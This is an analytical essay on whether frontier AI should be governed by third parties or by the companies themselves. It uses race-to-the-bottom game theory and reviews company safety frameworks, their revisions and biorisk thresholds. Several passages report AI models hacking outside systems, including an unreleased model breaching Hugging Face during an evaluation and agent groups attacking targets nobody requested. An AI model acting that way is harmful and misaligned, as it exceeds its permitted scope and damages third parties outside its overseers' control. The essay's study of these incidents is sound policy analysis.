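# Third-Party Governance and Self-Regulation of Frontier AI: The Race-to-the-Bottom Argument for Common International Rules

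## The dispute and the race-to-the-bottom argument

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the few companies that develop them. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, count a model as frontier if it performs no more than a year behind the state of the art. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, list notable examples, in which five of the eight developers are American and three are Chinese.

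The abilities that make frontier AI models useful for programming or biology can also help someone break into a hospital's network or make a weapon, and a model may do damage that nobody intended. Somebody has to judge whether a new model is safe enough to release. That could be the developer, a joint body set up by several companies, an independent auditor or a government. Under self-regulation, companies write, apply and enforce the rules themselves, alone or through a joint body. Under third-party governance, a body other than the developer and its customers sets the rules or checks that developers follow them.

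One argument for outside checks is that each company fears losing to a less careful rival, so it lowers its standards a little, and the others follow. Economists call this a race to the bottom. Countries that compete to host the companies may weaken their laws in the same way, so some people conclude that the rules must be similar everywhere.

### Who writes, who checks, who penalises

Most frontier companies have already published a safety framework, a policy on which capabilities the company treats as dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them. A capability threshold is the level of ability that triggers stronger safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls these promises "if-then commitments". For example, if tests show that a model could guide a beginner through making a pathogen, the company restricts who may use it. METR, a non-profit that tests AI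 models, compared twelve such policies in 2025. It counted nine with capability thresholds and eight with conditions for halting development, figures that *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) repeats.

People who argue about such policies often conflate three questions: who writes the standard, who checks whether a company meets it, and who can punish a company that does not. The answers differ among the usual arrangements.

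| Arrangement | Who writes the standard | Who checks | Who can penalise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's own framework | The company | Its own staff | Its board, or customers who leave |
| Joint industry body | The member companies | The body's staff, or other members | The body, at most by expelling a member |
| Private auditor | The company, a standards body or a legislature | An outside firm | Nobody, unless a contract or a law adds a sanction |
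| State regulator | A legislature or agency | Inspectors, or private firms under the agency's supervision | The agency or a court |

The checking takes several forms. An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do. An audit is a structured outside assessment of a company's practices or systems against stated criteria. It may draw on evaluations, but it also covers matters such as how the company guards its models against theft and who may overrule the safety staff. External verification is narrower than either. An outsider uses evidence the developer does not control to confirm that a particular claim is true or that the company followed a rule.

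Even the term "outside auditor" is ambiguous. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) sorts auditors into four types: public bodies, auditors appointed by a public body, auditors selected by the audited company, and the company's own. An auditor that depends on the company for repeat business has a reason to be lenient. A public body does not, but it hires slowly and has to build up expertise. Stein and colleagues draw on nine industries to conclude that public bodies should take part directly in the safety-critical tests that need access to a model's internals, and that private firms under public oversight can do much of the rest. Brundage and colleagues favour a larger role for private firms, because they doubt that most governments can keep pace with the technology and would rather not concentrate oversight in one institution. They still want governments to accredit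 the auditors and punish negligent ones.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence shows why it helps to keep the three questions apart. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed it on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that each company is to have internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. The companies will meet regularly to set standards. So the companies write the standard, an outsider does part of the checking, and nobody can impose a penalty under the accord, which President Trump called "morally binding". It is third-party governance on the second question, checking, and self-regulation on the other two. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026)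 reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start", while the White House adviser David Sacks treated the matter as settled.

### The argument in six steps

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield set out most of the reasoning in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), when all three worked at OpenAI.

1. *Safety costs time and money.* A careful developer pays for testing and research, delays releases, and sometimes abandons a product that would have sold.
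2. *Rivals gain from skipping it.* The first company to market can win customers who find it costly to switch later, and can secure scarce chips and researchers.
3. *Outsiders bear much of the harm.* A failure in a critical system would hit people who never bought the product. The damage may also exceed what the company or its insurer could pay, and in that case even strict liability leaves part of the cost with the victims.
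4. *Buyers cannot observe safety.* A customer cannot inspect a neural network any more than an airline passenger can inspect the flight software, so customers do not pay extra for care. Careless companies can make the same claims as careful ones at lower cost.
5. *Voluntary standards therefore fall.* Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, describe a ratchet in which each team trims its precautions slightly in response to the others, until no team gains by trimming further. The resting point may be very dangerous.
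6. *A rule in one country moves the problem to another.* AI companies can relocate fairly easily, so a strict national law may set off competition between countries for their business.

The first five steps support outside checks with penalties, but only the sixth supports common rules across countries. A reader can therefore accept the first five, reject the sixth and favour an ordinary national regulator. Common rules can also be justified without a race to the bottom. Bommasani and colleagues favour harmonisation between jurisdictions because it spares developers the burden of complying with many different laws.

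Each step is open to challenge. Askell and colleagues concede that the second may fail, because latecomers can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and they present their analysis as a study of the more pessimistic scenarios. They also argue that drug companies, which have strong reasons to hurry, do not race to the bottom because regulation, liability and market pressure already penalize them for failures. If so, competition is harmful only where these are missing or weak, as they were for AI in 2019. Reasoning from incentives alone cannot settle whether AI companies have actually weakened their standards or whether countries undercut one another.

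### Two developers, one choice

Askell and colleagues set out the problem as a table in which two companies each choose to cooperate, by developing responsibly, or to defect. They write the payoffs as letters. The version below uses illustrative numbers instead, with developer A's payoff first in each cell.

| | B is careful | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A is fast** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

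If B is careful, A gets 3 for being careful and 4 for going fast. If B goes fast, A gets 1 for being careful and 2 for going fast. A does better by going fast in both cases, and the same holds for B. In this Prisoner's Dilemma, both go fast and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each if both had been careful. The developers end up worse off even without counting the harm to outsiders, which the table leaves out.

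A does better by racing however much it trusts B. Let p be the probability that A assigns to B being careful. A's expected payoff is 3p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 2p if it is careful and 4p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 2p if it races. Racing is therefore better by 1 for every p, even when A is certain that B will be careful. A promise between the two gives neither a reason to be careful, even when both believe it.

Now add an auditor who catches a fast developer with probability q, and a regulator who then imposes a fine F, measured in the same units as the payoffs. (Askell and colleagues list fines among the things that reduce the gain from defecting, but do not work out a case.) The expected cost of going fast is qF. Against a careful rival, care wins if 3 > 4 − qF. Against a fast rival, it wins if 1 > 2 − qF. Both conditions come to the same thing:

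qF > 1.

Above that line, each developer does better by being careful, whatever the other does. The fine needed depends on how often auditors catch violations. If they catch one in four, the fine has to exceed 4, which is more than a developer can earn anywhere in the table. If they catch nine in ten, a fine of 1.2 is enough. In this game, neither detection nor a fine has any effect alone, however reliable the detection or large the fine. Auditors must also avoid condemning careful developers. If they do so with probability f, the condition becomes (q − f)F > 1, so no fine deters violations if auditors cannot tell careful developers from violators.

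### When the rule binds only one of them

Suppose A works in a country that has the audit and the fine, and B works in a country that has neither. B's payoffs are unchanged, so B goes fast. A can be careful and get 1, or go fast and get 2 − qF, which is less than 1, so A is careful. A gets 1 and B gets 4.

With no rule anywhere, A gets 2. A law that binds only A halves that payoff and doubles B's. A then has a reason to lobby against the law, and will leave the country if moving costs less than 1. A's government can see that its strictness benefits a foreign company. If the law binds both developers, each gets 3. This is the simplest case for harmonisation, and it explains why a company might sincerely want regulation yet oppose it in its own country until other countries adopt it.

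The table understates the value of one-sided restraint, because it assumes that B does not react to A's restraint and counts no public benefit from having one racing developer instead of two. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies that each choose how much of their computing power to spend on making models more capable. If all three race, the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent, an assumption taken from an earlier scenario. If one company alone slows to the pace that would be best for the industry as a whole, the other two cut their research from 50 to 35 percent of their computing power, and the risk falls to 57 percent. If a common rule binds all three, the risk falls to 6 percent. Slowing alone achieves about 27 percent of the reduction that the common rule does. These numbers illustrate a mechanism and do not estimate a real risk, but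 they suggest that one-sided restraint helps, though much less than its supporters would hope.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* uses "common" to mean a shared minimum floor and a shared way of measuring. In the game, the floor defines "careful" and the measuring method partly determines q, but each country still sets its own fine. Two countries could adopt identical texts, and if one of them never punished anyone, its developers would go fast. Countries with quite different laws could still get the same result as one another, so long as qF exceeds 1 in each. Mutual recognition, in which one country accepts another's certification without repeating the work, is safe only if the other country's inspectors are about as good at catching violations.

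### A smaller temptation

Change one number. Let a fast developer facing a careful one earn 2.5 instead of 4, and leave everything else alone. If B is careful, A now gets 3 for care and 2.5 for speed, so A prefers care. If B is fast, A still prefers speed, 2 against 1. There are now two stable outcomes, both careful or both fast, and game theorists call this a Stag Hunt. Which outcome the developers reach depends on what each expects of the other. A should be careful if

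3p + 1(1 − p) > 2.5p + 2(1 − p),

that is, if p is greater than two thirds.

Trust now affects the outcome, which it did not in the previous case. An auditor who could credibly report that B is keeping to the standard might raise A's confidence from one half to nine tenths, and no fine would be necessary. One-sided rules also look better. If a rule binds only A, with qF above 1, A will certainly be careful. B, knowing this, earns 3 by being careful and 2.5 by choosing speed, so B is careful too. A single country with a well-enforced law could therefore get the other to follow the standard without a treaty.

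Much of the dispute is therefore about whether the reward for outrunning a careful rival is above or below 3, the payoff when both are careful. Customers could lower that reward. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models businesses that build products on a provider's AI model and pay part of the cost when it fails. They will pay more for a safer model, which gives the provider a reason to invest in safety, and competition among the businesses generally raises that investment. This is close to the opposite of step four, but it holds only as far as business customers can tell a safe model from an unsafe one and suffer the losses themselves. Audits could help customers tell the difference, but they don't address harm to third parties. In the paper's analysis, auditing and fines also raise safety investment, but they lower the profits from adopting AI and may slow adoption.

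### Information can also make things worse

The case for information without penalties builds on an earlier model that also complicates it. In this model, by Armstrong and colleagues, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and picks a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The enmity between teams, e, ranges from 0, where a team does not mind a rival's success, to 1, where it minds as much as it would mind a disaster.

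When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, a team that cuts its safety level s by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth se to the team, where e is the enmity between teams. But the team would win anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster. The two effects balance when se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1. With μ and e both equal to 1, two teams settle at a safety level of 1/2 and five teams at 1/5, so the five-team race ends in disaster four times in five. If the enmity between the two teams is halved, they take full precautions.

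If two teams at the same settings learn how capable they are, the chance of disaster rises from one half to two thirds, whether each learns only its own capability or both teams'. When all capabilities are public, a team with a comfortable lead can still act safely, but a leader with a rival close behind takes fewer precautions. An evaluator that publishes how strong each company's model is may be supplying this kind of information.

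Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reach nearly the opposite conclusion in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. In their model, two firms continuously adjust their speed while safety research advances at a fixed rate, and they share a risk of disaster once capabilities get ahead of that research. Racing is the only outcome when this risk is low, either racing or restraint can last when it is intermediate, and only restraint lasts when it is high. Hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain because a firm can build a secret lead before its rival can respond.

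The two results differ mainly because of timing. Armstrong and colleagues' teams choose once, so they can use information to decide how fast to go but cannot respond to one another. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can slow down or speed up in response to their rivals. Real developers release one model after another and watch each other closely, which is closer to Fudenberg and Koh's model, though a company that believed the decisive lead was a few months away would again face something like a one-time choice. The kind of information also matters. Knowing that a rival is close behind encourages a developer to speed up, while knowing that the rival has kept to the safety standard encourages restraint. Outside checkers may find it hard to report that a developer has kept to the standard without also revealing how close it is to its rivals.

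### What the game takes for granted

In the table, each developer chooses between careful and fast, and everyone can tell which is which. Askell and colleagues admit that this is a simplification, because care comes in degrees, agreements can be vague, and a company may defect unintentionally if it fails to foresee a danger. A fine for going fast also requires someone to determine what counts as fast, and two developers may honestly disagree about whether the same test results show that a threshold has been crossed.

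It also treats care as one thing, while Gan's model separates safety effort from speed. The White House accord covers only safety effort. When Gan raises the share of computing power that every company in the model devotes to safety from 5 to 25 percent, the companies race harder, and the risk of catastrophe falls only from 75 percent to about 54 percent. An audit can work perfectly on the conduct it covers and still leave the incentive to race unchanged.

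The variable q stands for an auditor who sees the evidence, understands it and reports it honestly, even when the audited company chose and pays the auditor. Chemical plants and aircraft makers have tried versions of that arrangement. F stands for an authority willing to punish a large and perhaps strategically important company, and for a company that can pay. The nuclear industry's experience bears on whether peers can police one another when a regulator backs them.

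The game lasts one round, but real developers meet repeatedly, so they can reward care and punish carelessness. Askell and colleagues therefore think the single-round version is too pessimistic. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) uses a repeated game that lasts nine rounds on average. Unsafe work advances a company 1.5 steps a round, compared with 1 for safe work, but each unsafe choice adds to the risk that the company loses everything at the end. In this game, the careless company bears the risk it creates. How far that is true of frontier AI affects how much outside pressure companies need.

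A table with two established players leaves out newcomers, so it cannot represent the complaint, which Fudenberg and Koh attribute to several critics, that government intervention would mainly protect the incumbents. It also contains no evidence that companies or countries would move to escape a rule. The records of banking and shipping are a better guide to that.

Finally, the 3 in the top left corner depends on the standard for "careful" being the right one. If the standard omits a danger, strict enforcement in every country will make every developer overlook it at the same time.

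## Company safety frameworks under competitive pressure

Frontier companies have made written safety promises since 2023, which is long enough to check whether competition has weakened those promises. Companies may also have become less careful in practice, but outsiders can see much less of what companies do than of what they promise.

### The commitments of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. The commitments included testing models internally and externally before release, and protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Nine more companies signed later. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all sixteen on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at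 83 percent, and the average was a little over 50 percent. On the security of model weights, the average was 17 percent and eleven companies scored zero. A company can guard its weights well and publish nothing about it, so the scores measure disclosure better than conduct. They also cover a single period, so they cannot show a decline.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish safety frameworks, to define the level at which a risk becomes intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. The last commitment made no exception for a company whose rivals went ahead with such models.

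### OpenAI's exception

In April 2025, OpenAI added a provision to its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, saying it "may adjust" its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risk landscape had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. An internal advisory group makes recommendations on such matters, and OpenAI's leadership decides without needing approval from anyone outside the company.

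The condition about overall risk is easiest to meet when the risk is already high. Suppose a rival releases a model with no safeguards that helps novices attack power grids. A second such model with weak safeguards adds little danger, because attackers already have the first. If several companies adopted OpenAI's clause, each could lower its safeguards to just above those of the most careless developer and truthfully argue that its own change added little risk. This is close to the ratchet that Armstrong and colleagues described, except that these companies' safeguards would stay slightly above the lowest level.

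The duty to acknowledge an adjustment publicly at least makes a retreat visible. But Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause and to OpenAI's decision to make previously mandatory testing for disinformation risks voluntary. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the new text, found that it committed the company to little and that OpenAI had not yet worked out how to respond to a model at "Critical", its highest danger level. This omission became important in 2026.

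### Anthropic's conditional promises

Under the old version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic committed to pause if it could not meet the safeguards required at each capability level (Williams and Freund, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*). Version 3.0, dated 24 February 2026, removed that commitment. The current version, 3.4, separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what others do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following" the recommendations "unilaterally" (*Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2026).

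Anthropic gives a collective action problem as its reason. It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this situation "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for. According to Firstpost, the company attributed the decision to "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Semafor quotes an Anthropic executive who told *TIME* that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead."

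Anthropic replaced the old promise with three that depend on its competitors. Two of them apply only to "highly capable" models. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if its arrival coincides with a rough doubling of the pace of AI progress, plausibly due to automated research. The last row of the table shows the case the promises don't cover.

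| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence shows that no competitor is about to | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay as needed while it believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that all competitors with such models, or about to have them, can make that argument | Match or exceed their overall risk reduction, and delay until it can |
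| A competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |
| A careless competitor is level or close behind | No specific commitment, though Anthropic "would strongly consider" pausing |

In the two-developer game, a careful company facing a fast one gets the worst payoff, and Anthropic no longer promises to accept that outcome. Its second commitment resembles the careful choice in the Stag Hunt, which depends on trusting the other player. But the commitment holds only if Anthropic has strong evidence about every relevant competitor, so a single secretive company can void it. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which scenario applies. Outside checks on rivals could supply some of that information.

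Anthropic's chief executive and a designated staff member, the Responsible Scaling Officer, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that rivals' systems pose similar risks, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body within Anthropic's governance, must also approve. Anthropic must then publish an analysis comparing its models and safeguards with its competitors'. These rules make it harder to cite competition casually as a reason to go ahead, but the company still makes the decision itself.

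Anthropic regards self-regulation as second best. It writes that third parties should probably govern all relevant frontier developers and judge whether their safety arguments are good enough. Where countries regulate, it wants them to harmonise their rules, including standards of evidence, "to avoid a race to the bottom."

Google DeepMind had taken a similar position by February 2025, in the second version of its Frontier Safety Framework. The company described some of its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, because they would protect society only if all relevant developers adopted them, and wrote that its own adoption might depend on whether others did the same. That wording is vaguer than OpenAI's or Anthropic's because it doesn't specify what a rival would have to do or how far Google could then relax its safeguards.

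### Other revisions

Companies made most changes to these documents without citing competitors. Anthropic's change log covers eight revisions since the first version of September 2023, some of which loosened requirements for plausible technical reasons. In October 2024 the company extended one limit on the time between full evaluations from three months to six, because the shorter interval had led its teams to favour frequent tests over thorough ones. It also stopped automatically requiring stronger safeguards when a model reached a certain level of autonomy. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for the next safety level before its models reached the current one, but added a new threshold for weapons development.

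The revision of 14 May 2025 looks more suspicious. Anthropic changed its third level of security so that it no longer had to withstand sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee trying to steal a model. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it placed under that level. The company argued that the dangers came mainly from outsiders tricking the model into misbehaving, or from sabotage by the model itself, and depended little on theft by the few employees capable of it. That may well be right, but a company that had just realized it could not meet its own standard might have made the same change.

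Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, complains that requirements "got changed somewhat when inconvenient." He also credits the policy with getting Anthropic to build stronger safeguards and, by example, leading OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write their own frameworks, an idea that lawmakers in California and New York later put into law.

The 2026 revisions also require Anthropic to publish a roadmap of safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on the risks of its models. The company calls the goals public targets, not hard commitments. Since April, the Trust has been able to demand an outside review of a risk report, and it must approve the reviewers. In July, the company narrowed internal access to the fully unredacted reports, which it must now show to at least 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance. The policy's commitment to stop is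 now weaker, but on the whole it requires more disclosure.

### Testing time and delayed models

The best-known evidence about conduct is an April 2025 *Financial Times* report that OpenAI was giving testers days to examine new models, when they had once had months. The Decoder noted that OpenAI's revised Preparedness Framework appeared shortly after these reports. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, treats the cuts as a response to the same competitive problem that led Anthropic to drop its pledge. That is plausible, but the framework also relies on automated tests backed by in-depth reviews. Automation can shorten testing without making it worse, but it cannot easily shorten the time an expert needs to think of a danger that nobody has written a test for. An outsider could not tell which kind of time OpenAI saved without knowing what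 the testers stopped doing.

By Anthropic's own account, no pause had yet put it at a disadvantage against careless rivals when it withdrew the promise. It acted in anticipation of that disadvantage, so Thomas overstates the case when he writes that the competitive structure left Anthropic "no choice." The withdrawal is good evidence that competition puts pressure on companies' promises, but it does little to show that any particular model was released with weaker safeguards.

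The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July 2026. Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026) records that OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists. In September the *New York Times* reported that executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that account is accurate, dismissing the warnings was more serious than any change to a safety framework's wording, but it does not by itself prove that the executives acted out of fear of a rival.

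OpenAI also slowed down that summer. During an evaluation, one of its unreleased models had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Separately, early tests suggested that another model, Astra, might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused training for two weeks, kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, and stopped many other Astra and cyber-related projects until they met a tougher security standard. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the new monitoring added about 20 percent in computing overhead.

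OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating, its first for any model, in *Path to Astra* on 1 September and said that the rating required stronger safeguards. Gibson (2026) reports in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* that the company then postponed the launch to strengthen them.

OpenAI paused even though it had close rivals, which a simple race to the bottom would not predict. But it did so after disclosing an embarrassing breach, when carrying on as before would also have hurt the company. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the company later said the pause had weakened its competitive position, and argued that a developer holding back alone can lose ground. Competition evidently leaves room for a pause of some weeks, but it is much less clear whether it leaves room for one of six months.

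OpenAI also announced in August that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, most of which dated from 2023. As recently as May, OpenAI (2026) had called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The timing is awkward because the company was revising its rules as a model approached the highest level in them. But those rules had left the response to that level largely unspecified, so some revision was necessary. The rewrite could make the standard stricter or looser.

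### The call for a slowdown

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to pace automated AI research. According to the statement, each company and each country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down unilaterally. Some signatories help make these companies' decisions, including Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic.

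Other employees left. In April, Thomas had already mentioned a spate of resignations over safety. Gibson reports that Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, quit in September and accused the leading companies of gambling with people's lives. Such resignations show that some insiders consider the companies' standards too low. They are weaker evidence that the standards have fallen, because a researcher might resign over the same level of caution once the models become more dangerous.

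On 12 September, a few days after Coxon's resignation, Anthropic's chief executive published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), calling for a slowdown. His two reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that the Hugging Face breach had shown that groups of AI agents could attack targets nobody had asked them to attack. He fears that a similar group, with the abilities he expects within 6 to 12 months, could take over much of the internet.

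Amodei commits Anthropic to only one unilateral step, giving outside evaluators access similar to that of employees. He does not propose that the company slow down alone. Common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress would require the other companies in democratic countries to take part, and a wider slowdown would require agreements with authoritarian governments. He argues that coordinated pacing would allow more time for safety work without sacrificing commercial advantage or the American lead.

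His rivals responded warmly. Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right," and Altman told employees that OpenAI was considering slowing development. Semafor reported that earlier in the year the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no single company could slow down without regulatory input. This agreement is some evidence that the competitive pressure is real, since a company that believed it was comfortably ahead could slow down on its own.

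A company that says "we cannot stop alone" has an interest in saying so. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that a commercial race makes the risks worse but observes that Anthropic is winning it while preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown that binds everyone would suit a company in the lead, and a company would say it cannot stop alone whether or not it wanted to stop. Karpf concludes that the industry should not police itself.

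The White House, by contrast, holds that companies worried about their own models are free to slow them down. Mascellino reports that President Trump has resisted calls for new safety rules and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. On this view, the September accord is enough for now, though its text leaves open the possibility that its measures could become law.

OpenAI's summer pause partly supports the White House's position, since no law required it. But the dispute is over how much a company loses by slowing down when its rivals do not, and the freedom to slow down does not reduce that loss. A company may delay its own model, but companies that agree to delay together may breach antitrust law, which forbids many agreements between competitors. Thomas raises this problem, and Amodei writes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need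 government support. The government could remove the antitrust obstacle without imposing any safety standard of its own.

### Erosion or learning

Anthropic (2026) presents version 3.0 as the result of experience, writing in its announcement that it had learned a great deal about the policy's benefits and shortcomings in more than two years. This need not be an excuse, since a rule written in 2023 for models that did not yet exist was bound to contain mistakes, and never revising it would also be careless.

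But part of what Anthropic learned was that other developers might not accept the same limits and that governments were slow to impose them. The two readings overlap here, because a company that gives up a burdensome precaution after learning that its rivals will not take it is doing what the race-to-the-bottom argument predicts. Anthropic's own explanation of this revision confirms that competition weakened the promise. One can still defend the decision by arguing that Anthropic would have broken the old promise under enough pressure and that it is better to say so in advance.

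For the less explicit revisions, the timing and direction of the changes are the best evidence of whether a company was learning or yielding to competition. A company that has learned that a requirement is useless should want to drop it even without rivals, should be able to point to the test or incident that showed this, and should tighten other rules when the evidence supports doing so. A company yielding to competition would cut expensive requirements shortly before they would have delayed a product or shortly after a rival's release. Anthropic's longer interval between evaluations fits learning fairly well. The timing of its May 2025 change to the security standard fits competition, although the stated reasons fit learning.

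Competition can also produce a race to the top. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes how this is supposed to work. Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice persuaded them, and those companies then take more interest in the practice. Amodei also says that Anthropic has several times given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. If so, competition for staff raises standards while competition for customers lowers them, and the balance may differ from one practice to another. Cheap practices that candidates can see should spread. Long delays cost a great deal and recruits may never hear about them, so one would expect erosion there.

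A good test would follow one company over several releases and record how many hours its experts spent on each model, what share of its computing power went to safety, which warnings its managers overruled, and how long it delayed each release. If competition is making the company less careful, these measures should worsen when a rival catches up and recover when the company regains its lead. If the company is learning, they should change in response to its test results and incidents instead. Companies themselves hold nearly all of these records.

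## When developers judge the same risk differently

A company under no competitive pressure could still misjudge how dangerous its model is. Each frontier developer writes its own thresholds, chooses its tests and decides what the results mean, so two companies can examine equally dangerous models and reach different conclusions in good faith. Biological weapons risk is the best area for comparing developers' judgments, because most safety frameworks cover it and some companies run the same tests.

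### Where the companies draw the line

Anthropic and OpenAI released flagship models on 1 and 3 September 2026. Each published a system card, a report on the model's abilities and safety tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the same model with stricter and looser safeguards, respectively. OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Both companies distinguish help with known weapons from help with new ones.

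| | Anthropic, Mythos 5.1 | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Lower threshold | CB-1: significant help for people with a basic technical background in making and using known weapons | High: meaningful help for novices in creating known severe threats |
| Higher threshold | CB-2: the model can stand in for the rare specialists needed to develop a new weapon | Critical: the model helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole engineering cycle alone |
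| Main evidence on the higher threshold | Experts' ratings of work done with the model | Four prediction tests with numerical pass marks |
| Judgement | Treated as CB-1, below CB-2 | Treated as High, below Critical |
| Safeguards | Filters that block requests in real time; only vetted researchers get full access to dual-use biology | Training to refuse dangerous requests, plus filters |

The lower thresholds are nearly identical, but the higher ones differ. A model meets Anthropic's if it can replace a specialist and OpenAI's if it can help one, which is easier. In June 2026 Anthropic placed the previous version, Mythos 5, below CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models and thought that without safeguards Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Taken literally, OpenAI's wording might have put such a model at Critical.

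Anthropic had recently reworded CB-2. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the old text was about assisting moderately resourced teams with expert backing, and Anthropic described the new text as a clarification. The new text reads more like a higher bar, but Anthropic did not use the change to relax its safeguards. It restricted Mythos 5's help with dual-use biology, research that could serve either medicine or weapons, and kept the restriction for Mythos 5.1. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* proposes adding formal levels between CB-1 and CB-2, since companies already make real decisions in that range.

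Other developers' wording varies more. In the September 2025 version of its framework, Google DeepMind set its threshold at the point where a model gives low- or medium-resourced actors enough help to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale. Under xAI's August 2025 framework, the finished product should answer fewer than one in twenty restricted questions, regardless of what the model knows. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese developer, uses yellow lines as early warnings and red lines as limits. In July 2025, after testing its own and other companies' models, it could not rule out that most of them had crossed the yellow line for biology and chemistry.

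Meta's early 2025 framework reserved the Critical level for a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario and whose risk Meta could not mitigate (quoted in Ayobami, 2025, *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*). Read literally, this threshold would no longer apply if a rival had already released a model that enabled the same scenario. Ayobami also observes that Meta required safeguards only once a model had every ability a scenario calls for, whereas OpenAI or Anthropic might act when it had only some of them.

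### One virology test, two pass marks

SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, produced the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions about laboratory problems. A model gets credit for a question only if it picks every true statement and no false one. When SecureBio gave the test to 36 virologists, they averaged 22.1 percent. Anthropic considers a model's score notable if it reaches that average. OpenAI uses a threshold of 31 percent, its estimate of the 80th percentile among the virologists. A score of 27 percent would therefore be notable by Anthropic's standard but not by OpenAI's.

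By 2026 the gap no longer mattered, because both companies' models scored nearly double the higher mark. Mythos 5.1 got 58 percent in Anthropic's testing. Astra got 56 percent by OpenAI's count, or 63 percent with refusals counted as correct. SecureBio tested a pre-release version of Astra, left out the questions it refused, and got 58 percent. Astra's three scores span seven percentage points, while SecureBio's score for Astra matches Anthropic's for Mythos.

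OpenAI ran three further tests for its High level. With refusals counted as correct, Astra passed two of them and failed the third, on errors in published laboratory protocols, scoring 45 percent against a threshold of 54 percent. OpenAI treated the model as High as a precaution and said it might revise that judgment after trials in real laboratories.

The two companies' methods differ most on the higher threshold. In one of OpenAI's four tests, the model has to predict how mutations affect a human protein's function. Astra scored 0.40, below the pass mark of 0.60, and it also missed the other three marks. OpenAI set most of these marks after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and it calls them preliminary.

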